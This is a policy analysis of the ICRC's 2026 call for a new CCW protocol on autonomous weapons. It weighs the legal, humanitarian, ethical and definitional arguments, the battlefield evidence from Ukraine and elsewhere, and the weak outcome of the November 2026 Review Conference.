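# The Red Cross call for a protocol on autonomous weapons, and what the November 2026 conference decided

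## What the ICRC asked states to do in June 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to begin negotiating a treaty on such weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), due in Geneva that November. The ICRC made the request in a short advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

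The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision, to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

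### The ICRC, the CCW and the consensus rule

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a neutral and independent organisation that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. It initiated the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how wars may be fought and whom and what may be attacked. The ICRC's mission includes promoting and strengthening that law (ICRC, 2021), so calling for new weapons law is part of its ordinary work.

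The ICRC is not a state, so it can attend CCW meetings and submit papers but has no part in the decisions. Its influence depends on whether governments listen. Paul Scharre, then vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from the ICRC on this subject. He thought its position was nuanced and drew on the views of both campaigners, some of whom wanted a total ban, and the US government, which pressed for compliance with existing law.

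The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework treaty. The convention contains general provisions, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins the CCW becomes a High Contracting Party, and each protocol binds only the states that consent to it. The CCW has 128 parties, according to the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

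About every five years, the parties hold a Review Conference to review the treaty and set future work. Their recommended agenda for the seventh, recorded in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of their previous annual meeting, included proposals for additional protocols. The conference therefore had the power to do what the ICRC asked and an agenda item under which to do it. Between conferences, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, does the preparatory work. Since 2017 it has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the CCW's name for the weapons at issue.

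Both bodies work by consensus, so a decision passes unless a party formally objects. States have also used procedure to obstruct work well before any final decision. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes CCW meetings at which some states prevented substantive debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers or insisting on informal sessions. The United Nations recorded that in September 2025 three regional groups of states reported having no candidate to chair that year's annual meeting. One of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, later nominated Uganda's ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate. The ICRC wanted a treaty negotiation to start in this forum a year later.

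### The argument of the June paper

The ICRC starts from the claim that autonomous weapons are already in use and spreading fast. The strength of that claim depends on which weapons count as autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the longer legal paper behind the ICRC's advocacy, includes among its examples mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before diving on a target), the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and similar systems that protect vehicles. With the major exception of mines, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and with a human operator who can nearly always intervene.

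So the weapons that are "here" are mostly old, defensive and supervised. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) in August said the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed battlefield use. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own list unless the reporter meant a narrower class, presumably newer machines that select targets, including people, with little supervision. The ICRC's stronger point is that armed forces are loosening the limits on where and against what they use these weapons, while swarms and artificial intelligence (AI) enter the targeting process.

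The next concern is the user's loss of control. After a person activates or launches the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user chooses a profile, an area and a period of time, but not a particular target. This is why the ICRC says that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

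None of this requires AI, because a buried mine works the same way, with weight as the profile. The ICRC adds that AI, particularly the non-deterministic kind (which can respond differently to the same input), "exponentially increases unpredictability". The June paper contains no measurement to support "exponentially", which is best read as emphasis. In the legal paper, the ICRC is more exact and worries about machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, so that the user can no longer understand, predict or explain what it will do.

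The ICRC says the loss of control raises humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns. The humanitarian concern is greater harm to civilians and combatants. The legal concern is that IHL requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. A commander who does not know which target the weapon will strike has to make those judgements in advance, for every strike it might make across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. If the target profile describes a truck, for example, a truck carrying shells at noon may produce much the same sensor readings when it carries a family that evening. The commander's advance judgements become less reliable as the area and period grow, which is why the ICRC proposes limits on both.

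The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to what it regards as, in effect, handing life-and-death decisions to machines. This objection would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone, so better engineering could not answer it, though it could in principle answer much of the humanitarian and legal concern. A government that does not share the ethical premise will find the case for banning weapons aimed at people much weaker.

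The ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons will spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. A treaty among states would affect these groups mostly indirectly, by limiting which weapons states build, sell and lose.

The ICRC says existing IHL restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". The June paper does not specify which answers are missing. It also says new rules would have practical benefits: clarity for developers, fewer costly redesigns, lower legal risk and common standards across countries. These points seem meant for defence ministries and manufacturers, who might not be persuaded by the ICRC's other arguments.

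The ICRC wants a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the others. The prohibitions would cover weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating IHL, including unpredictable ones and those that target humans directly. The restrictions would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Under these rules, a navy could keep its anti-missile guns, but nobody could lawfully deploy a drone that targets people by their heat or shape.

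The ICRC describes this approach as "widely supported" and says that the GGE's working draft, known as the rolling text, is based on it. The June paper does not distinguish support for the two-tier structure, which many states backed, from support for the ICRC's own list of what belongs in the upper tier. Two months later, the ICRC (2026) was still recommending that the GGE's draft include a prohibition on weapons that target humans directly, but a reader of the June paper alone could easily think that the draft already had one.

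Finally, the ICRC argues that states should act soon because "taking action early pays off". Its example is the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. It also lists the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Armed forces had used most of those weapons on a large scale before states banned them, so these treaties are evidence that bans can work, but little evidence that acting early helps. States can also abandon a ban after agreeing to it. A Reuters report in ThePrint from March 2026 mentions recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia.

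The claim that autonomous weapons are already a reality is consistent with the claim that states can still act early, because the early action concerns only the unacceptable weapons. The argument therefore depends on how far those weapons have already spread.

The ICRC also disputes the promise that new weapons will be more precise and more humane, arguing that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. This is a fair answer to a general promise but weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because those wars involved many kinds of weapon, and commanders decided how to use them.

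### The three requests

The paper closes with three things that the ICRC calls on states to do:

1. "further strengthen the GGE Chair's rolling text";
2. reaffirm how urgent it is to begin negotiations on regulating autonomous weapons, including through a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee;
3. "use the 2026 CCW Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new Protocol".

They follow the calendar of meetings. The GGE had one session left to improve the text, from 31 August to 4 September. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, would meet in October and November, and the Review Conference would open on 16 November.

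The second request concerned the General Assembly, which has no authority over the CCW and whose resolutions do not bind states. But its First Committee decides by vote, so a large majority there can record a wish that one state could block in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that a 2025 committee resolution had already called on the CCW parties to complete the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The ICRC now wanted states to call for negotiations to begin.

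Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked governments for much the same in its own briefing of August 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also told states that they had another procedural option if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate by consensus. The ICRC's three requests include no such fallback. In a joint appeal published by the ICRC that same month, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called the conference the "clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate, although any party there could block that decision.

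### How the request took shape

The parties to the CCW first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. They held three, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online record of the talks. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017. By then the ICRC had been urging states for two years to agree on limits of some kind.

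By 2018, states openly disagreed about how to proceed, and the disagreement persisted. The GGE's report for that year listed four options: negotiate a legally binding instrument, adopt a political declaration, continue discussing human-machine interaction and how existing law applies, or add nothing, on the view that IHL was sufficient. The group repeated the same four in 2019 without choosing one.

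In 2019 it did agree on a list of 11 Guiding Principles. Ten of them came from the year before, and the ICRC (2019) welcomed the new one, on human–machine interaction. The principles affirm, among other things, that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed the list by consensus, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported that they could not agree to start a formal process towards a legal instrument. The list was easier for all of them to accept because much of it restates obligations they already had.

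The GGE was less successful in the next round. According to Digital Watch, it ended its 2020 work without a substantive report, and in 2021 it could not reach consensus on how to describe its discussions.

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC published the position on which its later request is based. It recommended new legally binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that apply force against persons, and to limit all others. The substance of the ICRC's recommendations has changed little since, but its approach to getting them adopted has changed more. In 2021 it supported the CCW talks without asking for a protocol, and it allowed that common policy standards and good practice guidance could complement the law. After a GGE session in 2023, it urged states to launch formal negotiations.

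On 5 October 2023, in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, Guterres and Spoljaric asked political leaders to negotiate and conclude a binding instrument by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that "we must not cross". They also gave a reason for new law that the June 2026 paper leaves out, which is that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules of IHL apply to these weapons. By this reasoning, one purpose of a treaty is to settle disagreements about existing law.

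Six weeks later the CCW parties gave the GGE a new mandate, which set out what the group had to produce, by when and under which rules. According to the United Nations, the GGE was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. It would meet for ten days a year, finish if possible before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference. Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but the mandate did not require one.

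The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments that had disagreed since 2018 about whether to have a treaty to work on one text. "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, and "nature" here means legal force. The experts could therefore draft a sentence barring the use of any weapon whose effects the user cannot predict, without deciding whether it would become an obligation in a protocol, a pledge in a declaration or advice in a set of guidelines.

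The drawback was that a finished text would not show whether any government was willing to be bound by it. A government could accept the whole text in September and refuse a treaty in November without contradicting itself. Both camps could also find support in the rest of the mandate. The parties told the GGE to take into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols, all of which are binding, but in the same sentence they mentioned "other options".

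The drafting went better than the record of 2020 and 2021 had suggested it would. By November 2025, 39 parties had jointly assessed the rolling text as ready to serve as a basis for negotiation. The ICRC (2025) cited their assessment and urged the parties to begin as soon as possible in 2026. In March 2026, however, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to the Reuters report in ThePrint. He also pointed out that even non-binding elements were hard to agree by consensus. By June, the ICRC was asking states to start negotiations in 2026, although it had earlier wanted them to finish that year.

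### What would count as meeting the request

The June paper treats three preliminary matters as more settled than they were. Governments have to accept that existing IHL needs additions. They have to find a definition that covers the weapons the ICRC fears without including so many others that armed forces reject it. Drafters have to turn "unpredictable" and "targets humans directly" into rules that a commander or an engineer could apply. If any of these efforts fails, a negotiation could still open, but negotiators would have little to work with.

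The first request can be assessed by comparing the text the GGE adopts with the draft the ICRC reviewed in August 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC said that draft captured much of the substance of the discussions. It wanted states to keep the existing content and recommended, in particular, adding a prohibition on targeting humans and a provision confining the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as a tank. The ICRC also called the existing draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiation, so the third request can go ahead if the GGE adopts the draft undiluted, but the draft will have been strengthened only if the GGE adds new substance.

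States will meet the second request if the First Committee adopts a resolution in 2026 that presses them to begin negotiations. Another reference to "future negotiation" would make no progress beyond 2025.

The third request matters most, and a decision of the Review Conference meets it only if it satisfies three conditions. States must commit to negotiating, not just to discussing, considering or formulating elements. They must negotiate a protocol, or at least an instrument that they have agreed in advance will be legally binding. And the conference must launch the negotiations itself, rather than leave a later meeting to decide whether they should begin. In June the ICRC set no date for finishing the treaty, so the lack of a finished text at the end of 2026 does not count against the result.

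## Deciding whether new law is needed

The ICRC argues that new law is needed because autonomous weapons are "already a reality" and existing IHL leaves important questions about them open. Governments that resist a treaty mostly dispute the legal claim, but the factual claim also needs checking because the reports behind it vary greatly in quality.

### Evidence from the battlefield

Whether a reported weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selected the target. In its legal paper of December 2025, the ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or "lock on" to a target a person has already picked. It also excludes software that recommends targets to a human decision-maker.

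By that test, most of the AI on drones in Ukraine does not count. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) reports that earlier Russian and Ukrainian models use AI only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has selected the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, describes this as the only use of machine vision at scale so far. Footage rarely shows whether a pilot or the software selected the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone. In a video that Ukraine's Azov Brigade shared in April 2026, a red square marks a Russian truck as the drone's potential target, but the square would look the same whoever or whatever had picked the truck.

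The boldest claim that drones have killed autonomously comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published in June, reports his account of a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Speaking at a press event at Ukraine's embassy in London, he said that ten quadcopters flew to an area on the front line, switched to an AI-controlled "Terminator mode", and searched for anything to attack. He also said that his present company had not taken part. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

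Nobody appears to have watched the drones strike. According to Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), there was apparently no video feed, and piloted drones that checked afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The bodies don't establish that the autonomous drones killed them, because artillery, mines and piloted drones also kill people on a front line. Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, boasted that "we know everything will be dead", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), but finding a couple of bodies after sending ten drones falls short of that claim. If his account is accurate, though, the drones did select human targets on their own.

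Company representatives at the same event said that Ukraine's government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. This seems to conflict with Kramer's description of "last mile" software, unless they meant that AI is not allowed to make the final choice of target.

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target, most likely a propane tank, based on its training.

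The drones in this series of attacks had no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. This shows that no pilot was steering by radio, but the same would be true of an older drone flying to fixed coordinates. The more important evidence came from the onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They could also read its code, which they said showed the types of object it would recognise and attack. The Times photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, the account of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article.

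If the account is right, people chose the petrol station and the software was to choose the tank. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded before reaching a tank, so the three deaths are evidence of unreliable navigation more than of software mistaking a civilian for a soldier. Unless the station was serving the Ukrainian army, the most serious legal wrong was the human decision to send a drone there, which existing law forbids. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI.

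The Russian and Ukrainian armies are still experimenting with such drones. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

The ICRC's sources on the spread of "offensive" autonomous weapons include an older case from Libya, which is well known but provides little information. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel added that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target in any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody.

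In the Middle East, some of the best-known reporting concerns target-recommendation software, which the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army was using one such system, Lavender, in Gaza, and that officers approved the names it produced. Both sides in Sudan's civil war use drones heavily, but the number of attacks doesn't show how many were autonomous, because a person still chooses the target when a pilot steers the drone or it flies to set coordinates. To establish whether a drone chose its own target, investigators need evidence like the recovered computer with readable code that they had in Zaporizhzhia.

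*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 21 November carried by ABC News, cites activists as saying that armed drones that can strike independently have been used in "some select instances" but not rolled out widely. The ICRC can also be right that autonomous weapons are "already a reality", because it counts mines and ships' anti-missile guns. The record for newer weapons consists of tests and a handful of attacks, some of them poorly evidenced. That is enough to support an argument about acting early, but far too little to show how often such weapons hit the wrong target, and much of the argument about new law depends on that error rate.

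### One attack under existing law

Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from reaching enemy troops along ten kilometres of road. A pilot could watch the road through a drone's camera and strike trucks one at a time. Or the commander could launch six loitering munitions that circle for three hours and dive on anything matching the profile of a cargo truck. The same IHL rules apply either way, but a commander who launches the loitering munitions has much less information to apply them with.

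The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A truck often qualifies only through its use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it is used that way. The pilot can watch soldiers climb in, but a commander using the loitering munitions has to judge in advance every truck that might come along within three hours, without knowing which trucks will come or what they will be carrying.

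The ICRC concludes that activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack, which IHL prohibits, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike, or does not know what else might trigger one. It describes using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand as "tantamount to blind firing".

The proportionality rule in IHL also prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on when and where the strike happens. A truck on an empty stretch of road may be standing beside a market ten minutes later. If it carries shells, destroying them is worth less once the guns they were meant for have withdrawn. The pilot can estimate the harm and the advantage for the truck on the screen, but the commander who has launched the munitions has to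 estimate them for strikes whose time and place are unknown.

The rules on precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. A pilot who sees children in the truck can steer away, but nobody can divert a munition that accepts no commands after launch. The ICRC does not accept the weapon's speed as an excuse for this. If a piloted drone is available and would let someone intervene, the rules may require the commander to use it instead.

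Targeting people is more difficult because a person's legal status can change within seconds. IHL forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds, but there is no agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the ICRC (2026) warns of possible violations of the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared). It adds that police forces might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

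The commander on the road can regain much of the missing knowledge by limiting the task. If troops have closed the road to civilians, and the munitions fly for ten minutes and react only to tanks, few outcomes are possible and the commander can judge them all beforehand. The ICRC's analysis therefore implies that autonomous weapons can be lawful, but only within tight limits. Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty yet spells out those limits.

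### Whether existing law is enough

Russia held that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons and saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Russia agreed that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide what form the control should take.

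The ICRC's legal paper supports this view more than its June advocacy paper would suggest. In the legal paper, the ICRC says that its recommendations are "grounded in existing IHL principles and rules" and that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of the limits it wants. A weapons review is a legal check that a state carries out while developing or buying a weapon, to determine whether IHL or other international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state has to repeat the review if a modification changes how the weapon works. If the present rules, properly applied, already lead to these limits, Russia can fairly ask what a treaty would add.

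The ICRC replies in part that a reviewer must be able to predict what the weapon will do, and that machine learning can make this impossible or, if the software keeps changing, put the review out of date. Each government also reviews its own weapons by its own reading of the law. The written duty to conduct these reviews is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which neither the United States nor India has joined, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

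The better reply is that states read the existing rules differently, including on what counts as an "attack". Suppose the six munitions destroy five army trucks and then hit a sixth beside a school. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander may weigh the advantage of destroying all six trucks against the total harm to civilians. If each strike is a separate attack, the strike beside the school must be justified on its own. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, and would let a commander consider the wider advantage only when the strikes belong together, as when several munitions target the radars of one air-defence system. It acknowledges that views differ on what makes up an attack. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and others have long maintained that commanders should assess military advantage for the attack as a whole. Whether the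 sixth strike was lawful could depend on which reading is right, and Russia's statement does not settle that.

The United States objects to a treaty but agrees that some questions need clearing up. At the September meeting it asked for further work on how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons, and on when and how a state should review a modified system. It also wanted governments to exchange information voluntarily about their own practice, because the technology and the ways armies use it are changing quickly. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has produced a manual suited to such work, with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and questions about IHL compliance for each. The argument for this approach is that a treaty fixes its wording early, when governments may still misunderstand what they are regulating.

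Earlier in the same meeting, Austria and Switzerland had argued for going further. Austria wanted legal clarity, warned that a "myriad of national approaches" risked undermining the application of the law, and said that more deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Switzerland accepted that several significant questions needed clarifying but thought this should happen in negotiations. It wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

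So the disagreement with Russia is largely over the factual question of whether armed forces are drawing materially different conclusions from the same rules. The record on "attack" suggests that they can. The disagreement with the United States is harder to classify. Both sides want clearer rules, but they differ on whether shared guidance would make national practices more alike without an obligation to follow it. Answering that requires a prediction, and governments' answers will also depend on how much freedom they want to keep.

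### Whether the weapons would reduce harm

Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce the harmful effects of force. Kramer reports that some experts go further and think the law should one day require weapons to have AI. A weapon with a camera can check what is below it before it strikes, which an ordinary shell cannot do.

This is a serious argument, and the rules on precautions could come to support it. If an autonomous weapon really did spare more civilians than the alternatives, the duty to choose the least harmful means would favour using it. But "more precise" can mean that a weapon selects the right target more reliably or that it hits the selected target more accurately, and the ICRC distinguishes the two. A munition may accurately hit the truck it was aimed at when that truck is full of refugees. Guidance systems have made weapons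 far more accurate, but that alone does not show that autonomous weapons would select the right targets more reliably.

The comparison also depends on what the self-targeting weapon is compared with. A self-targeting drone may well do better than unguided artillery but worse than a drone with an attentive pilot. In the experts' example, a shell aborts when its camera detects civilians, but a person has already chosen the target. One can favour that kind of software without letting a weapon select whom or what to strike.

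The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* responds to claims that military AI will protect civilians by contending that these technologies often increase the risks to them. The ICRC makes a better argument in the legal paper, which says that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. The enemy will try to hack and deceive them, and they may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. Results from a test range will therefore tend to overstate their reliability in war.

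Evidence could in principle settle this factual dispute. Investigators would need to know how often autonomous weapons and their realistic alternatives strike civilians when used in similar places against an enemy trying to fool them. Russia gave no figures to support its claim, and the ICRC's June paper gives none to rebut it. The Zaporizhzhia crash is a single incident, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

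### Who answers for a mistake

The ICRC's legal paper states that humans remain answerable for attacks but otherwise leaves accountability outside its scope. The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known concern about accountability in 2007. He considered a case in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer did not intend it, the commander could not foresee it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible, and that using such weapons was therefore wrong.

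An obvious objection to Sparrow's argument is that a person always decides to launch the weapon. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander who activates a weapon without understanding its likely effects has already carried out an indiscriminate attack. The commander can therefore be blamed for that decision without proof that they intended the particular deaths. This answers much of Sparrow's argument, but it doesn't cover a careful commander who had sound reasons to trust the weapon and was unlucky. Armies already face that case with ordinary weapons. If a guided bomb's steering fails and it falls on a house, there may be no crime, and most people do not conclude that guided bombs are unacceptable.

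The practical problem is harder to solve, because after a bad strike investigators have to reconstruct what the weapon sensed, why it selected that target and what its user knew. In Zaporizhzhia they could read the code because nobody had encrypted it, but they cannot count on that again. Several people may also have contributed to the error, from those who chose the training images to those who set the area and time. At the September meeting, France listed putting accountability into practice among the matters experts still had to work on. Better records and a clear assignment of duties would deal with much of this, and either a treaty or national regulations could require them. The question of values is whether it is tolerable for a weapon to kill someone unlawfully, or by mistake, when no individual deserves the blame.

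### Stigma and security

India objects that a treaty could hinder technology that has other uses. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, it said that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies and should not impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use.

The ICRC replies that states have banned several weapons designed to harm people and still developed similar technology for use against objects. Anti-vehicle mines and lasers that damage equipment remain lawful. A treaty could likewise govern a drone and its use without restricting the computer inside it. Yet the Zaporizhzhia drones also show why India might worry. Nvidia described the module as a consumer product that it sells to students, developers and start-ups, and the module held both the images for navigation and the code for recognising targets. Only the software separates a permitted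 function from a restricted one. A treaty on weapons need not restrict such modules, but suppliers and export authorities might still become wary of them.

India also reminded the meeting that states "inhabit different security realities", which may be the more important point. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and an autonomous drone needs no pilot and no radio link for the enemy to jam. A government that expects its opponent to field such weapons will hesitate to give them up first. The ICRC says the same reluctance among military powers has prevented the complete elimination of anti-personnel mines. It wants states to agree on rules before armies come to depend on the weapons, which was possible with blinding lasers because nobody had fielded them. This argument is less convincing now than when the ICRC first made it in 2021, because Russia and Ukraine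 are both testing self-targeting drones in the middle of a war.

Whether a ban would hamper civilian research is a factual question, and the ICRC's examples are evidence that it would not. How much military risk a state should accept for the sake of a common rule depends partly on what its rivals would do and partly on how it weighs its own soldiers' lives against those of civilians elsewhere.

### The ethical argument

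The premise of the ethical case is that a human being should make the decision to kill another, because a human can recognise the other as a person and hold back. A weapon that strikes when sensor readings match a profile does not recognise anyone as a person or decide to hold back.

A critic can point out that much lawful killing in war is already impersonal. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and may never learn who was there. If a machine killed fewer people than the crew does, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths. The usual reply is that someone chose to shell that place at that moment, based on information about it, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves both undecided. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A weapon that is active for one minute over one trench differs little from a shell, so the reply supports limits on area and time at least as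 well as it supports an outright ban on weapons aimed at people.

The ICRC also appeals to precedent. States have banned anti-personnel mines while leaving anti-vehicle mines lawful, and they have banned blinding lasers and the use against people of bullets that explode inside the body. These bans show that weapons law can protect people more strictly than objects. But as the ICRC explains, states adopted them because the weapons were indiscriminate or caused unnecessary suffering. None of the bans depends on whether a human or a machine made the final choice. The Martens Clause offers a more direct way to bring ethics into the law. This old provision preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent, but the ICRC left it outside the scope of its legal paper.

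If trials showed that autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers with ordinary weapons do, Russia's claim about reducing harm would become much stronger and the ICRC's humanitarian argument would weaken. Governments that accept the ethical objection would still have a reason to want new law, because that objection doesn't depend on the tr
ial results. Other governments will want to see the results first.

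## Deciding which weapons the rules would cover

A government that accepts the case for new law still has to determine which of its weapons the law would cover. The ICRC would include any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. The GGE worked for three years on a longer description, which its chair called a "working characterization" because a treaty would need its own definition.

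The *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) defines a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it, with no human operator stepping in while it does so. Governments argued over nearly every word of this definition because the other provisions on LAWS apply only to weapons that meet it.

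### The wording of December 2025

The ICRC's definition has two functions, selecting a target and applying force. The December text adds a third, identifying the target, and covers only systems that perform all three. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair had just put "identify" back into the text, and that a few observers feared it would narrow the scope. If an analyst labels nine vehicles in an aerial image as tanks, and a munition then picks three of them to hit, the munition meets the ICRC's definition. Under the December text, its owner could argue that the rules don't cover it because a person identified the targets.

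*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) breaks the duty to verify a target under international humanitarian law into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and picking out the individual target. Because the duty concerns the actual person or object to be struck, Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. The analyst in the example may have done much of the first three parts but left the last to the munition.

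The words "functionally integrated" determine how much equipment counts as one weapon. An air-defence battery may have its radar, command post and launcher on separate vehicles. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the GGE's debate on the morning of 31 August, records Russia insisting that the text cover such dispersed systems. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape the rules by moving the targeting computer to another vehicle. Israel feared that the phrase would also cover outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. The United States proposed saying that the components' "integrated functions" enable the system to identify, select and engage, and several governments were willing to consider that wording.

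Subparagraph A of the December text provides that a weapon still meets the description if a human operator sets the "parameters of the target(s)". Without this provision, the description would cover almost no weapons, since somebody always decides what kind of thing an autonomous weapon will react to.

Under subparagraph B, which deals with the word "lethal", a weapon remains a LAWS even if someone uses it without killing anyone, for example to destroy a building. Russia objected that the GGE's mandate concerned lethal weapons, and wanted the main sentence to require "causing death to a person". Norway replied that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen the result. That is a strong objection to Russia's wording, but a weaker one to "with lethal force", which the United States, India and Israel preferred, because those words can describe what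 a weapon is able to do. Austria and Panama thought the addition had no basis in IHL, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage.

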